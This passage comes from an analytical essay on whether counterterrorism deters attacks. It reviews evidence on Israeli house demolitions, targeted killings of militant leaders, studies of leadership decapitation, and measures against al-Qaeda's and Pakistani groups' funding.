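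Fallah found better evidence that arrests reduced suicide bombing. From May 2002 onward, each additional arrest in a district was associated with about 2 percent fewer bombers from that district the following month, and this result held in every version of the analysis he tried for that period. Over the whole uprising, the effect was not significant. Arrests probably worked at least partly by removing the people who organized attacks, but Fallah does not separate that effect from fear among those still free.

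Benmelech and colleagues also found that curfews were associated with more suicide attacks, and took this as another sign that indiscriminate measures backfire. But they compared curfews and attacks in the same month, and the army imposed curfews where it was hunting for attackers, so the attacks may have led to the curfews. When Fallah used the previous month's curfews, the link was no longer significant. He also points out that their analysis of individual towns and villages still counted demolitions across the whole district. When he counted demolitions by locality, their effect was not statistically significant, though again the estimates were imprecise.

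Fallah argues that demolitions might not deter because people willing to die for revenge will hardly be stopped by the loss of a house. He cites a study of 101 suicide attacks in the uprising, in which revenge was the main motive for 71 of the bombers. This evidence, which includes statements in farewell videos, comes only from people who went ahead, so it cannot show how many others gave up the idea for their families' sake.

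Benmelech and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *When Deterrence Backfires*, a later study that also examines how demolitions affected Palestinian political views, describes the earlier findings on how counterterrorism affects future attacks as contradictory.

### Punishing people who did nothing

Benmelech and colleagues classify punitive demolition as selective because the army chose the houses of known offenders. Critics object that the bomber is dead and that those who lose their home are usually his wife and children, according to an interview published by IGCC, a University of California research institute. Human rights organizations call the practice collective punishment, which Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits, along with punishing any protected person for an offense he or she did not personally commit. They also call it discriminatory, because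 Israel has never demolished the homes of Israeli civilians who committed similar attacks. The Israeli Supreme Court answered that attacks by Jews were not on a scale that made deterrence necessary.

Israel's main defense is that demolition "is not a punitive measure. It aims, rather, to deter," as one Israeli judge wrote while acknowledging that a mother and her children would lose their home. Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power to destroy private property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Meir Shamgar, a former attorney general and Supreme Court president, argued that "military operations" include any effective military response, not only fighting. The Red Cross reads the term more narrowly, as action by armed forces with a view to combat.

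The distinction between deterring and punishing is hard to maintain here, because a demolition can deter the next bomber only by hurting the last one's family, and it hurts them just as much whatever the army intends. But the argument makes the policy's legality depend partly on whether it works. Israel loses its claim of military necessity if demolitions don't deter. Even if they do, the objection under Article 33 remains, because the article has no exception for effective collective penalties.

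Israel resumed punitive demolitions in mid-2014, and that November several Israeli human rights organizations petitioned the Supreme Court to stop them. Three justices unanimously rejected the petition. According to Fallah, they relied on the army's assessment and on an early draft of Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2010). The justices held that deterrence was a legitimate military necessity and that only disproportionate demolition would violate Article 53.

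The draft only weakly supported the decision, even if its statistics were sound. Benmelech and colleagues had already noted in its abstract that the effect faded with time and distance. They studied suicide attacks, which had ended with the Second Intifada, but the army was now demolishing the homes of people who had killed Israelis in other ways. They had no data on where those attackers came from, and they warned in the published article that demolitions might even increase such attacks.

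The justices in this and other cases urged the government to examine from time to time whether demolitions work and to present data to the court. Fallah, citing a 2021 book by the legal scholars David Kretzmer and Yaël Ronen, says the court has instead continued to accept the army's word. The practice was still in force when he wrote in April 2023, and since 2014 the army had demolished or sealed 116 homes of Palestinians who had carried out fatal attacks.

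## Leaders and the threat of targeted killing

Israel destroyed the homes of bombers' families partly because it could not punish the bombers themselves. It could still punish the commanders who sent them, and from 2000 onward it killed many of these men. A targeted killing is a government's deliberate killing of a particular person, usually with a missile or in a raid. Scholars call killing or imprisoning a group's top leader "leadership decapitation". Governments do this mostly to weaken the group, but each killing also gives the surviving leaders a reason to think about their own safety.

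### Whether leaders fear for their lives

Men who organize suicide attacks seldom carry one out. Brad Roberts, an American defense analyst, wrote that al-Qaeda's leaders "are inspired by martyrdom – but not their own". A leader who wants to live may weigh an attack against his own life if a government can find and kill him. During the Second Intifada, Israeli officials passed lists of wanted Palestinians to the Palestinian Authority, which shared them with the armed groups, and a few of the men listed put themselves in custody to avoid a missile strike.

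Davis and Jenkins disagreed. They rated the prospects of deterring bin Laden and similar leaders as poor, because such men were highly motivated and had already allowed for retaliation. A leader who wants to stop may also fear being killed by followers who feel betrayed. Davis and Jenkins didn't object to trying, but thought that "a betting man would favor a broader strategy". They also thought a threat might stop even a reckless leader from doing a specific thing at a specific time, and gave the example of Saddam Hussein, who changed course drastically when he calculated that he should.

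Bin Laden's last years suggest that the threat of being killed does not always stop a leader from planning attacks. The United States hunted him for almost a decade after September 11, yet Price (2012) reports in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that the papers American forces took from his house in 2011 indicated he was still heavily involved in planning attacks.

Daniel Byman, a historian of Israeli counterterrorism, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Do Targeted Killings Work?* that the biggest effect of targeted killings is often what a group does not do. Leaders who fear being killed keep moving, stay off the telephone and avoid large groups of followers, so they have trouble guiding the organization or enforcing their will. They may also start hunting for traitors. This is deterrence of a kind, since fear has changed the behavior of a living leader. But he has given up telephone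 calls and meetings rather than terrorism, and his group suffers much as it would if he were partly out of action.

A leader will give up terrorism only if he also believes that the hunt for him would then end. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, doubts that al-Qaeda's leaders could have believed this after the United States vowed to crush them. More strikes do not solve this problem if they endanger leaders who stop as much as leaders who continue. Suppose extra strikes raise a leader's chance of being killed this year from 0.6 to 0.8 if he continues and from 0.4 to 0.6 if he stops. Stopping lowers his risk by 0.2 both before and after the increase, so the extra strikes put him in more danger without giving him more reason to stop.

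### Hamas after Yassin and Rantisi

Israel killed Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of the Palestinian Islamist group Hamas, in March 2004. Less than four weeks later it killed Abdel Aziz Rantisi, who had taken over in Gaza. Hamas vowed revenge and kept the name of Rantisi's successor secret. At the end of August, two Hamas bombers blew up buses in the Israeli city of Beersheba, killing 16 people, in what the group called revenge for the two men. But in March 2005 Hamas joined other Palestinian factions in Cairo and declared a period of calm until the end of the year, on condition that Israel stop its attacks and release prisoners. In January 2006 it won the Palestinian parliamentary elections.

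The claim that targeted killings caused this restraint is based largely on an earlier series of killings. Shmuel Bar wrote for the Hoover Institution in 2008 that during Israel's 2003 campaign, activists at every level had to consider that moving around might get them killed. He wrote that the leadership eventually adopted "a de facto moratorium on suicide attacks" and that talk of a cease-fire arose in the same period.

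If Bar is right, Hamas was already holding back when Israel killed Yassin, and the Beersheba bombing was a lapse provoked by the killings of 2004. The truce came eleven months after Rantisi's death, which is a long delay for a reaction to fear, although Bar argues that this kind of deterrence takes hold only after leaders have had time to assess their situation.

The word "moratorium" is also too strong for the Palestinian groups as a whole. The Israeli records that Benmelech and colleagues used show about three suicide bombers a month through 2003 and a little over one a month in 2004 and 2005. These figures cover all the groups, so Hamas may have held back more than its rivals did.

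Israel was also making suicide attacks harder in other ways over the same period. It began building a barrier around the West Bank in 2002, and guards stood at the doors of restaurants and bus stations. By 2004, bombers who might once have reached a crowded café were attacking checkpoints or blowing themselves up outside their targets. Arrests, which Fallah linked to fewer bombings, had also risen sharply since 2002. These measures could have caused most of the fall in attacks even if the threat of being killed had not deterred any Hamas leader.

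Hamas had other reasons to want quiet. Israel was preparing to withdraw from Gaza, which it did in the late summer of 2005, and Hamas planned to compete in upcoming elections. The terms of the truce give some support to the deterrence explanation, because Hamas asked Israel to stop its attacks in return for calm. But the killings were only part of what Hamas wanted Israel to stop, and a group can ask for this because the attacks are damaging it, whether or not its leaders fear for their own lives.

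It also matters which leaders made the decisions. Bar says that Yassin had almost total operational authority until his death, but also that the political leaders in the West Bank and Gaza had almost no influence over military activity. He says that Hamas's leaders in Damascus financed and directed that activity and were less sensitive to Israeli pressure. These claims can all be true if control moved to Damascus when Yassin died. In that case, Israel killed the leader it could most easily threaten and left decisions about attacks to people it could threaten less.

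Bar calls the deterrence that Israel achieved temporary and fragile. He thinks it depends on recent use of force and starts to wear off at once. He also concedes that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution, since a leader who sees that Israel is on high alert may only postpone an attack until the alert ends.

Bar's best example of restraint is Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement. In February 2008 a bomb killed Imad Mughniyeh, one of its most senior figures, and Hezbollah did not fire across the border in response. Bar explains that its leaders knew an attack would let Israel retaliate more effectively than it had in their 2006 war, so they suppressed the urge for revenge. He also credits Hezbollah's discipline, since its fighters obeyed the decision.

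On this account, Hezbollah held back from avenging the killing of a leader mainly because it feared another war, in which it would lose fighters, weapons and buildings. Later that year an Israeli general warned that Israel would flatten any village from which Hezbollah fired, as it had flattened the group's Beirut stronghold in 2006. The threat did not deter Hezbollah indefinitely. It began firing on Israel on October 8, 2023, the day after Hamas attacked from Gaza, and in September 2024 Israel killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah.

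### Four Taliban commanders

The Taliban were fighting a war in Afghanistan rather than sending occasional bombers abroad, so researchers could look for changes soon after a commander's death. *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (Wilner, 2010) compared Taliban activity before and after four of their leaders were killed. One was Mullah Dadullah, whose associates kidnapped the Italian journalist Daniele Mastrogiacomo in March 2007, about two months before coalition forces killed Dadullah.

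Wilner found that after the killings the Taliban fought less professionally and succeeded less often. They also chose different targets, and their morale fell. He concluded that targeted killings can weaken both a group's capability and its motivation.

The loss of professionalism and the lower success rate are what one would expect from removal alone, since fighters who lose an experienced planner make more mistakes even if nobody has been deterred. Fear may have contributed indirectly if the remaining commanders stayed in hiding and supervised less. Evidence of deterrence would be that commanders whom the coalition had not yet attacked ordered fewer operations, or avoided the kinds that got others killed.

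The group may have changed targets because it lacked the skilled planners needed for harder ones, or because a frightened commander wanted to avoid attacks that would draw attention to him. To tell which, an analyst would need to know whether the new targets were safer for the commander or merely easier for his men. A shift from storming government compounds to planting roadside bombs, for example, would fit both explanations.

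Falling morale comes closest to the psychological effect that deterrence requires, but it is hard to measure in an enemy force. Tired and gloomy fighters may also keep fighting because their commanders insist on it, or because the fighting is where they live.

Four killings are a small sample, and comparing the periods before and after each one can't rule out other causes. Fighting in Afghanistan rose and fell with the seasons, so violence would usually drop after an autumn killing even if the killing had no effect. Coalition forces may also have killed commanders during larger offensives that would have disrupted the Taliban anyway. Comparing the dead commanders' men with Taliban units elsewhere in the same weeks would have dealt with some of these problems.

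Killing the top leader seems to have achieved less. An American drone strike killed Akhtar Mansour, the Taliban's overall leader, in May 2016. A year later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Killing Mullah Mansour Work?* examined whether attacks had fallen. James Mattis, the American secretary of defense, had called the year "pretty disastrous for the Taliban", but the review found hardly any evidence of that beyond Mansour's death. By the Pentagon's count, the Taliban and other insurgents carried out 4,480 attacks that caused casualties in the six months before he died, so they had a large organization that did not need him to direct each operation.

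These findings are compatible, since a field commander's men may depend on his particular skills, while a movement of many thousands can replace its political head. The Taliban went on to retake Kabul in August 2021.

### Why the cross-national studies disagree

Several scholars have compared large numbers of groups to find out whether removing leaders works. Jenna Jordan, in *When Heads Roll* (2009), concluded that it does not and may even backfire. Price disagreed, as did Patrick Johnston in his study of insurgencies, *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012). Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau, in *Leadership Matters* (2017), asked what kind of violence follows a killing.

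| Study | Cases | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | 298 cases of leadership targeting, 1945–2004 | Whether a group survived more than two years after losing its leader | Decapitation was ineffective and often prolonged groups that would otherwise have dissolved |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008 | The risk of ending for groups that had and had not lost a leader | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
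| Johnston | 118 attempts to kill or capture leaders in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns | Successful attempts with failed ones | Success made a war likelier to end and the government likelier to win |
| Abrahms and Mierau | Militant groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Palestinian groups | Violence after successful attempts with violence after failed ones | Groups that lost a leader shifted their attacks from military to civilian targets |

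Much of the disagreement between Jordan and Price comes from how long they waited for a group to end after it lost its leader. In Price's data, 131 groups lost a leader to death or capture, and only 40 of them, about 30 percent, ended within two years. By Jordan's standard the other 91 count as failures. But 93 of the 131 had ended by 2008, and Price thinks it unfair to judge any counterterrorism policy by whether it destroys a group almost at once. The longer the wait, though, the more likely it is that something else contributed to the group's end.

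Price used a survival model, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live with and without a treatment. The model estimates how much an event multiplies the risk that a group will end in a given period, and it can include groups that were still active when the study stopped. If 5 in 100 comparable groups would normally end in a year, multiplying the risk by 3.6 means that 18 would. He also adjusted for each group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the wealth of the states it attacked.

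The results also depend on which groups a study includes. A widely used database lists 856 terrorist organizations, including a German group whose only attack was throwing bags of paint at a ministry. Price mostly limited his sample to groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal. Tiny groups often disappear before any government goes after their leaders, so including many of them would make groups that never lost a leader look short-lived, and decapitation look useless.

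Jordan and Price also differ on which groups are vulnerable. Price found that religious groups normally lasted longer than nationalist ones but were almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader, perhaps because followers depend on the leader to interpret the cause. Size made no difference. Age did. Killing or capturing a leader multiplied the risk of ending by more than eight in a group's first year and by about half as much after ten years, and Price says it may have no effect after about twenty. (His formula still gives a doubled risk at twenty years, so "no effect" presumably means that the estimate is too uncertain to tell from zero.)

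By that measure, bin Laden's death came late, since al-Qaeda was already more than twenty years old. Jordan's later book, *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), reports that leaders and analysts predicted right after the raid that it would cripple the organization. Al-Qaeda named Ayman al-Zawahiri as bin Laden's successor about six weeks later, and it also survived Zawahiri's death.

Groups that lose leaders may already be in trouble, because a police force with good informers is more likely both to catch a leader and to destroy his group by other means. Price adjusted for this only roughly, by using national income as a proxy for the strength of a state's counterterrorism. Johnston handles it better by comparing groups whose leaders were killed with groups whose leaders escaped. These groups should otherwise be similar, since whether a missile hits often depends on luck, such as a target leaving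 his car a minute early.

But a comparison of hits with misses provides very little evidence about deterrence. A leader who has just survived a missile strike understands the threat at least as well as one who hears that a colleague has died. Bar notes that narrow escapes did not much damage Israel's reputation for being able to reach its enemies. If hits and misses are equally frightening, the comparison cancels out the effect of fear and measures only the effect of losing the leader. Johnston's results are therefore good evidence for incapacitation, but they would be the same whether or not the survivors were afraid.

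Abrahms and Mierau's finding suggests that killing an experienced terrorist leader can lead to more attacks on civilians. They argue that his subordinates become freer to follow their own preferences, and Shapiro showed that operatives often want more violence than their leaders do. Bar saw a similar effect among the Palestinians, where killings increased the risk to surviving leaders but frequently disrupted their chains of command and made their decisions harder to carry out.

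Threatening to kill a leader reduces his group's violence only if he is afraid enough to order a halt and has enough control to make his men obey. Each killing may make the next leader more afraid but leave him with less control. Hezbollah could hold its fire in 2008 partly because its chain of command was intact.

These results are compatible, since a government that kills a leader may shorten his group's life by years and still face more attacks on civilians in the following months.

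### Killed, captured or dead of illness

Price's data allow a rough test of whether fear plays any part. Some scholars argue that killing a leader deters his successors, who expect the same fate. Price reasoned that if so, killing would raise a group's risk of ending, and it did. But so did capturing a leader, or capturing him and killing him later. The ranking of the three methods by effect changed between versions of the model, and the differences between them were never statistically significant.

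The similar effects of killing and imprisoning leaders count against the claim that the threat to a leader's life is especially powerful. They fit the simpler explanation that a group suffers because its leader is gone. They do not rule out fear, because a successor may also dread a life sentence.

Leadership changes that involved no threat are more telling. When Price looked only at the year of the change, the risk of a group ending was about 7.2 times as high after a killing or capture, 5.8 times after members threw their leader out, and 4.7 times after he resigned, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Over the longer run, groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents were 2.5 times as likely to end, even though several of them had time to prepare for the death.

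For comparison, the long-run figure for all changes of leadership was almost 3.5. The gap might reflect fear, but it could easily be chance, because the data include at most 16 natural deaths. Price used these deaths for a different purpose, to show that his main result did not come from weak groups losing leaders more often. They also imply that most of the effect of decapitation would remain if no successor were afraid.

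Price's explanation is that terrorist leaders avoid writing down how their groups work, because police might find the records, and avoid training deputies, who might overthrow them. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared no successor, and the group declined after his arrest. Drug cartels are also violent and secretive, but their profits attract a steady stream of replacements, and the cocaine trade continued after Colombian and American forces killed Pablo Escobar in 1993. Terrorist groups may have few people who can lead, even when many want to.

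Many people are willing to lead terrorist groups despite the risk of being killed or captured. Price recorded 204 killings or captures of top leaders in 131 groups, so at least 73 of them happened in groups that had already lost a leader that way. In most of these cases, someone had taken the job soon after the previous leader was killed or jailed. The count leaves out people who turned the job down, and groups that ended because nobody would take over would be the clearest successes of deterrence. Identifying those groups would require evidence about the candidates, not just records of when groups began and ended.

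## Financiers and the pursuit of al-Qaeda's donors

Terrorist groups usually replaced leaders whom governments killed or jailed. Analysts expected threats to work better on financiers. Davis and Jenkins described wealthy men "living the good life" while secretly supporting al-Qaeda. After September 2001 the United States and its allies threatened donors with frozen assets, prison and lawsuits. Al-Qaeda's income fell, but it is much less clear that fear caused the drop.

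### Where the money came from

*Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille of the 9/11 Commission staff, is one of the fullest public accounts of al-Qaeda's early finances. It found that Osama bin Laden did not fund al-Qaeda himself. He received about $1 million a year, rather than the $300 million inheritance American officials had long believed he had. That income ended in about 1994, when the Saudi government made his family sell his share of the family company and froze the proceeds. Sudan apparently seized his assets there when he left in 1996, and he reached Afghanistan with almost nothing.

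Al-Qaeda relied on donations, which the CIA estimated at about $30 million a year before the September 11 attacks. A core group of fundraisers, whom investigators call facilitators, collected money from individuals in the Gulf, especially Saudi Arabia, and from charities and mosques. Most of the money came in during Ramadan, when many Muslims pay zakat, the charitable gift that Islam requires of those who can afford it. Some imams passed zakat on to the facilitators. Al-Qaeda also had its own people in foreign branches of large charities, and it controlled a few charities outright.

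Al-Qaeda used couriers and hawala to move the money to Afghanistan. In hawala, a broker takes cash in one place, a partner elsewhere pays it out, and the two settle up later. Al-Qaeda had about a dozen trusted brokers. In one transfer, a Pakistani money changer moved $1 million from the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan, and couriers carried it over the border.

Many Gulf donors knew their money was going to al-Qaeda, and some wanted proof that the fundraiser worked for the group. Others thought they were helping the poor. Some gave to support the families of fighters in Afghanistan, which is hard to classify as either innocent or terrorist. The threat of punishment cannot deter people from funding al-Qaeda if they don't know they are doing it, but it may make them check where their money goes.

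In theory, a donor who knows his money goes to al-Qaeda should be among the easiest members of the network to deter. His gift is one of many and barely changes the chance that an attack succeeds, so by Trager and Zagorcheva's rule a small expected punishment should outweigh the benefit. He can also meet his religious duty by giving to an orphanage instead, but he will do so only if he thinks it is safe to give there.

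Deterring donors was unlikely to stop attacks directly, because attacks are cheap. The September 11 plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, less than 2 percent of al-Qaeda's annual income, and Roth and colleagues put the cost of the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa at about $10,000. Al-Qaeda paid the Taliban far more, an estimated $10 million to $20 million a year, for a safe haven. Losing half its donors would have endangered that refuge and its training camps long before al-Qaeda became unable to fund attacks.

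### What a donor stood to lose

On September 23, 2001, President Bush signed an order that froze the American assets of al-Qaeda and its supporters and barred Americans from doing business with them. Being listed in this way, which officials call designation, can ruin a merchant who trades in dollars but does little harm to a donor who keeps his money in Riyadh and gives in cash. The Treasury office that keeps the list, and that added the software project Tornado Cash to it two decades later, probably had no legal power over the main flow of money, from the Gulf to Afghanistan. By 2004 governments had frozen more than $136 million worldwide, including $36 million in the United States, but they froze very little of it after the first few months.

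Publicity may have worried rich donors more than the asset freezes did. Roth and colleagues thought people who feared being named on a list might have become more reluctant to support al-Qaeda openly, but considered the long-term effect unclear.

When the United Nations lists a donor, every member state has to freeze his assets. The Security Council first tried this in October 1999, but it gave the Taliban 30 days to surrender bin Laden before sanctions began, which left al-Qaeda operatives time to move money out of banks in Britain and Germany. After September 11 the Council also required every state to pass laws for freezing terrorist assets, and by 2004 about 170 could do so. But the United States had proposed some of its early names on weak evidence, and other governments became unwilling to freeze assets without more proof. International procedures also came to include waiting periods,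 which gave people time to empty their accounts. Those whose assets were frozen often found a way around the freeze within weeks.

A waiting period helps a legitimate businessman less than a courier. Even if the businessman moves his savings in time, banks will refuse to deal with him for years, which is his main loss. The UN list was therefore a serious threat to the kind of financier Davis and Jenkins had in mind, as long as a government knew his name and was willing to propose it.

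Prison is a harsher threat. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to give "material support" to a foreign organization that the State Department had listed as terrorist. Until then, prosecutors had to trace a donor's money to a particular attack, which was practically impossible. Under the new law, they had to prove only that he had given something of value to a listed group. The maximum sentence was ten years and is now twenty, or life if someone dies as a result. In 2009 a judge in Texas sentenced two leaders of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity convicted of funding the Palestinian group Hamas, to 65 years each on many counts.

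Al-Qaeda's donors had less reason to fear punishment. The State Department did not list al-Qaeda as a terrorist organization until 1999. Investigators usually lost track of money once it left the country, because the United States rarely had treaties giving it access to bank records in the relevant countries. It was also hard to prove what a donor had known. Above all, few of the donors lived in the United States, and a CIA expert described the American contribution to al-Qaeda as "minuscule". If the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, as the study that Sin cites suggests, a 65-year sentence in Texas would do little to deter a donor in Jeddah.

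Civil suits can reach people whom prosecutors cannot or will not charge. Under a 1992 law, Americans injured by international terrorism, and the families of those killed, can sue for three times their losses. After Hamas gunmen killed David Boim, an American teenager, in the West Bank, his parents sued American organizations accused of funding Hamas. In a 2008 opinion in the case, federal appeals judge Richard Posner reasoned that the threat of damages does little to deter the killers, who seldom have assets a court can take, but more to deter the people who finance them.

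The best-known case of this kind was against Arab Bank, a large Jordanian bank with a New York branch. In 2004 American victims of attacks during the Second Intifada, and their relatives, began suing the bank, accusing it of handling accounts for Hamas and passing Saudi money to the families of suicide bombers. The bank said secrecy laws abroad prevented it from handing over many customer records, and the trial judge told the jurors they could hold the missing records against it. In 2014 the jury found the bank liable for 24 attacks. It settled with the plaintiffs the next year, before a trial on damages. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2018 because the judge had wrongly told the jury that giving material support to a terrorist group always counts as an act of terrorism, but under the settlement there was no second trial.

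Private suits are less constrained by diplomacy than government threats are. An American president may let a donor go to keep an ally happy, much as Washington did not press Italy over the Achille Lauro hijacking, but a victim's family has no alliance to protect. The Arab Bank case went to trial over Jordan's objections. But it took ten years to reach a verdict and then failed on appeal, which makes it a weak threat to donors. Banks had more reason to worry, because they are easy to find and have a lot to lose. A bank can protect itself by dropping any customer who might cause trouble, including innocent ones.

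### Getting Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to act

The governments with real power over al-Qaeda's donors were in the Gulf. Davis and Jenkins had warned that finding ways to apply pressure was easy compared with getting allied governments to use them. They called Saudi Arabia a special case because it was an old strategic partner whose official form of Islam they considered part of the problem. The Saudi government had seized bin Laden's share of the family company, which showed that it could cut off a man it considered a threat to itself. But in 1997 it refused to let Americans question al-Qaeda's senior finance man, who had surrendered to the Saudis. It also left the regulation of charities to the religious establishment.

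The United States did not press very hard. Roth and colleagues report that before the attacks American officials gave priority to oil, Iraq, the Middle East peace process and ending Saudi support for the Taliban. Nor did they have much specific intelligence to offer. More than a year after September 11, the official who led the American effort wrote that the Treasury secretary still could not have told Congress who financed al-Qaeda. (The CIA maintained that it knew more than it could safely share with the Treasury.)

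The remark that finding levers is easy needs qualifying, because it was hard to find out which rich men had paid al-Qaeda. A donor who thinks nobody knows his name has little reason to fear even a government determined to punish him.

Saudi cooperation improved greatly after al-Qaeda bombed targets in Riyadh in May and November 2003. The government banned cash collections in mosques and required charities to send donations abroad through official channels. It accepted American training that it had long refused, and Saudi and American investigators began working together. It also acted against al Haramain, a Saudi charity with offices in at least 50 countries and a budget of between $30 million and $80 million a year. In January 2003 American officials suspected staff in 20 of its offices of helping al-Qaeda and allied groups. The two governments froze only two of its branches in 2002 but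 nine more in the first half of 2004, and the Saudis then announced they would dissolve it.

Saudi Arabia acted when the donors' money had become a danger to the kingdom. American pressure had also become more consistent by the spring of 2003, but Roth and colleagues gave more weight to the attacks.

Al-Qaeda's budget shrank after September 11. The Treasury's general counsel told the Senate Banking Committee that it had been more than $35 million a year before the attacks and was $5 million to $10 million afterward. But nobody knew the figures well. In December 2002, the same official had put al-Qaeda's annual income at $50 million, months after a UN monitoring group had put it at $16 million.

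Even an accurate figure would not show that donors had been deterred, because al-Qaeda no longer had to pay the Taliban or run large camps in Afghanistan. The end of the Taliban payments alone could explain a drop of $10 million to $20 million. Roth and colleagues suggest three reasons why less money came from Saudi Arabia after May 2003. Closer scrutiny may have deterred donors, which would be deterrence by punishment. The police had arrested or killed some of the best facilitators, which is incapacitation. Saudis may also have given more carefully because the violence had reached their own country, a change of heart that requires no threat.

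Earlier changes in giving suggest that donors' opinions mattered a good deal. Mainstream Gulf donors generally turned away from bin Laden after the 1998 embassy bombings, when hardly anyone was threatening them. Donations rose substantially, according to some evidence, after the United States attacked al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. A government's efforts to frighten donors may anger them and lead them to give more.

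Others doubted that the pressure would be enough. Basile (2004) pointed out in *Going to the Source* that al-Qaeda had the backing of wealthy donors and charities and also trained its operatives to support themselves. He wanted better international coordination and regulation of Saudi charities. A 2007 State Department report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Saudi Arabia*, still described Saudi donors and unregulated charities as "a major source of financing" for extremist and terrorist groups over the previous 25 years.

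A secret State Department cable of December 30, 2009, which WikiLeaks published a year later, described donors in Saudi Arabia as the most significant source of funds for Sunni terrorist groups worldwide, including al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani group. The cable, sent in the name of Hillary Clinton, then the secretary of state, credited the Saudis with important progress, such as detaining facilitators the Americans had complained about. But it said that although they took terrorism inside the kingdom seriously, they were hard to persuade to treat terrorist funding from the kingdom as a strategic priority. The cable told diplomats what to press for, so it focused on what remained undone, but it is still strong evidence that eight years of pressure on a close ally had not stopped the donations.

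The cable contained a similar complaint about Kuwait, which acted against people who plotted attacks there but was less inclined to act against those who financed attacks elsewhere. In 2008 the United States had designated the Revival of Islamic Heritage Society, a large Kuwaiti charity, for supporting al-Qaeda. The Kuwaiti government defended the charity and let it keep operating. Its donors could read in the newspapers that Washington considered them to be funding terrorism, but also see that their own government disagreed.

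Syria's civil war then showed that private donors in the Gulf had little fear of punishment when they approved of the cause and their government tolerated the fundraising. After 2011 Kuwait became a center for private fundraising for Syrian armed groups. Fundraisers appealed for money on Twitter and at evening gatherings in people's homes. Kuwait had no specific law against financing terrorism until 2013. In March 2014 David Cohen, the Treasury official in charge of combating terrorist finance, publicly called Kuwait and Qatar permissive jurisdictions. That August, more than three years into the war, the Treasury designated two Kuwaiti fundraisers, Hajjaj al-Ajmi and Shafi al-Ajmi, accusing them of raising money for the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate.

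RAND's table lists dishonor as a penalty, but dishonor works only if a donor's neighbors disapprove. Many people in the Gulf saw the Syrian rebels as defending civilians against a brutal government, and Gulf states and the United States were themselves arming some of the rebels. A man who raised money for a rebel brigade might therefore gain standing among his neighbors. The case fits the warning about allied governments, and such governments find it hardest to punish donors when the public admires them.

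### Money and attacks in Pakistan

Deterring donors is worthwhile only if less money leads to less violence, and it might not, because attacks cost so little. *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (Limodio, 2022) studies this question using a rule in Pakistan's tax system that depends on the price of silver.

Pakistan's government collects part of zakat. At the start of Ramadan it takes 2.5 percent of bank deposits above a threshold. Officials set the threshold at the price of 612.32 grams of silver and announce it only about two days earlier. When silver is expensive the threshold rises, so fewer people pay the levy, and those who are exempt tend to give more to charity on their own. Several Pakistani terrorist groups had legal charities. Hafiz Saeed, a founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, ran one until February 2018, although the United States was offering a $10 million reward in connection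 with him. Only Sunni Muslims pay the levy, so the silver price should affect donations in Sunni cities but have little effect in Shia cities.

Limodio first checked that the silver price changed how much people gave. A one-standard-deviation rise in the price, from its average of $9 an ounce to about $16, was associated with an increase in the average yearly gift in Sunni areas from 9,500 to 10,240 rupees (about $55 to $60). The effect was clearest among people with middle incomes, who exceed the threshold in some years but not in others.

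He then compared attacks in 1,750 cities over the 588 months from 1970 to 2018. A city had a 0.75 percent chance of an attack in an average month. When silver was at its average price, the chance was 0.24 percentage points higher in Sunni cities than in other cities during the month Ramadan began and the month after. When silver was one standard deviation more expensive, the gap widened by another 0.48 points, nearly two thirds of the average monthly risk. Sunni and other cities had followed similar trends before Ramadan, and the gap closed after the second month.

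| What Limodio compared | What he found |
|---|---|
| Types of attack | The rise came from bombings and armed assaults; kidnappings and other cheaper attacks barely changed |
| Sunni groups with other groups in the same city and month | Most of the rise came from Sunni groups |
| Places where more charities dealt in cash | The effect of dear silver was three to six times as large |
| Places with more charities of all kinds | Fewer attacks in the same months |
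| Eid al-Adha, a holiday when gifts do not depend on silver | No effect |

Attacks follow the gifts closely in time and place, which suggests that local cells are often short of money and cannot easily save it or send it elsewhere. Shapiro and Siegel had reached a similar view of underfunded operatives using a different approach.

Limodio also measured recruitment by training an algorithm to find recruiting messages among more than four million posts on six online forums. Recruitment did not rise with the donations, which he takes as a sign that the groups already had enough recruits. But where recruiting was one standard deviation above average, the extra money increased the risk of an attack by about 20 percent more than it usually did. At least in Pakistan, then, money was scarcer than volunteers, which is a reason to threaten financiers before foot soldiers.

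This is good evidence that money matters, but it supports deterring donors less than it first appears to. Limodio could not observe money reaching terrorists, and an 8 percent rise in gifts seems small for so large a rise in attacks. It could be enough if the extra gifts went disproportionately to charities that deal in cash. Nearly all of the effect came from the roughly 16 Ramadans when silver was in the top third of its price range. When silver was cheap, attacks did not fall below their level at middling prices. Deterring donors would cause a shortfall in gifts, and shortfalls did not visibly reduce attacks in this study, although windfalls increased them. Limodio also cautions that the findings are specific to Pakistan.

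The donors in his data were also very different from the rich men of the RAND study. They gave about $55 a year, mostly near home, and many surely did not know that any of it could reach a terrorist group. No government could sensibly threaten them all. It made more sense to target the charities that dealt in cash, or to influence which charities donors chose. Pakistan's information minister took the second approach in 2015, advising people to pay their zakat to institutions that save lives and not to those producing suicide bombers.

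### Wrongful listing and lawful charities

Redirecting gifts works only if donors have lawful charities and believe they can give to them safely. The campaign against terrorist finance damaged that belief, partly because it punished some people on thin evidence. Intelligence officers often knew that a charity's staff had met or telephoned known terrorists, but Roth and colleagues stress that it was much harder to show that the charity had funded them.

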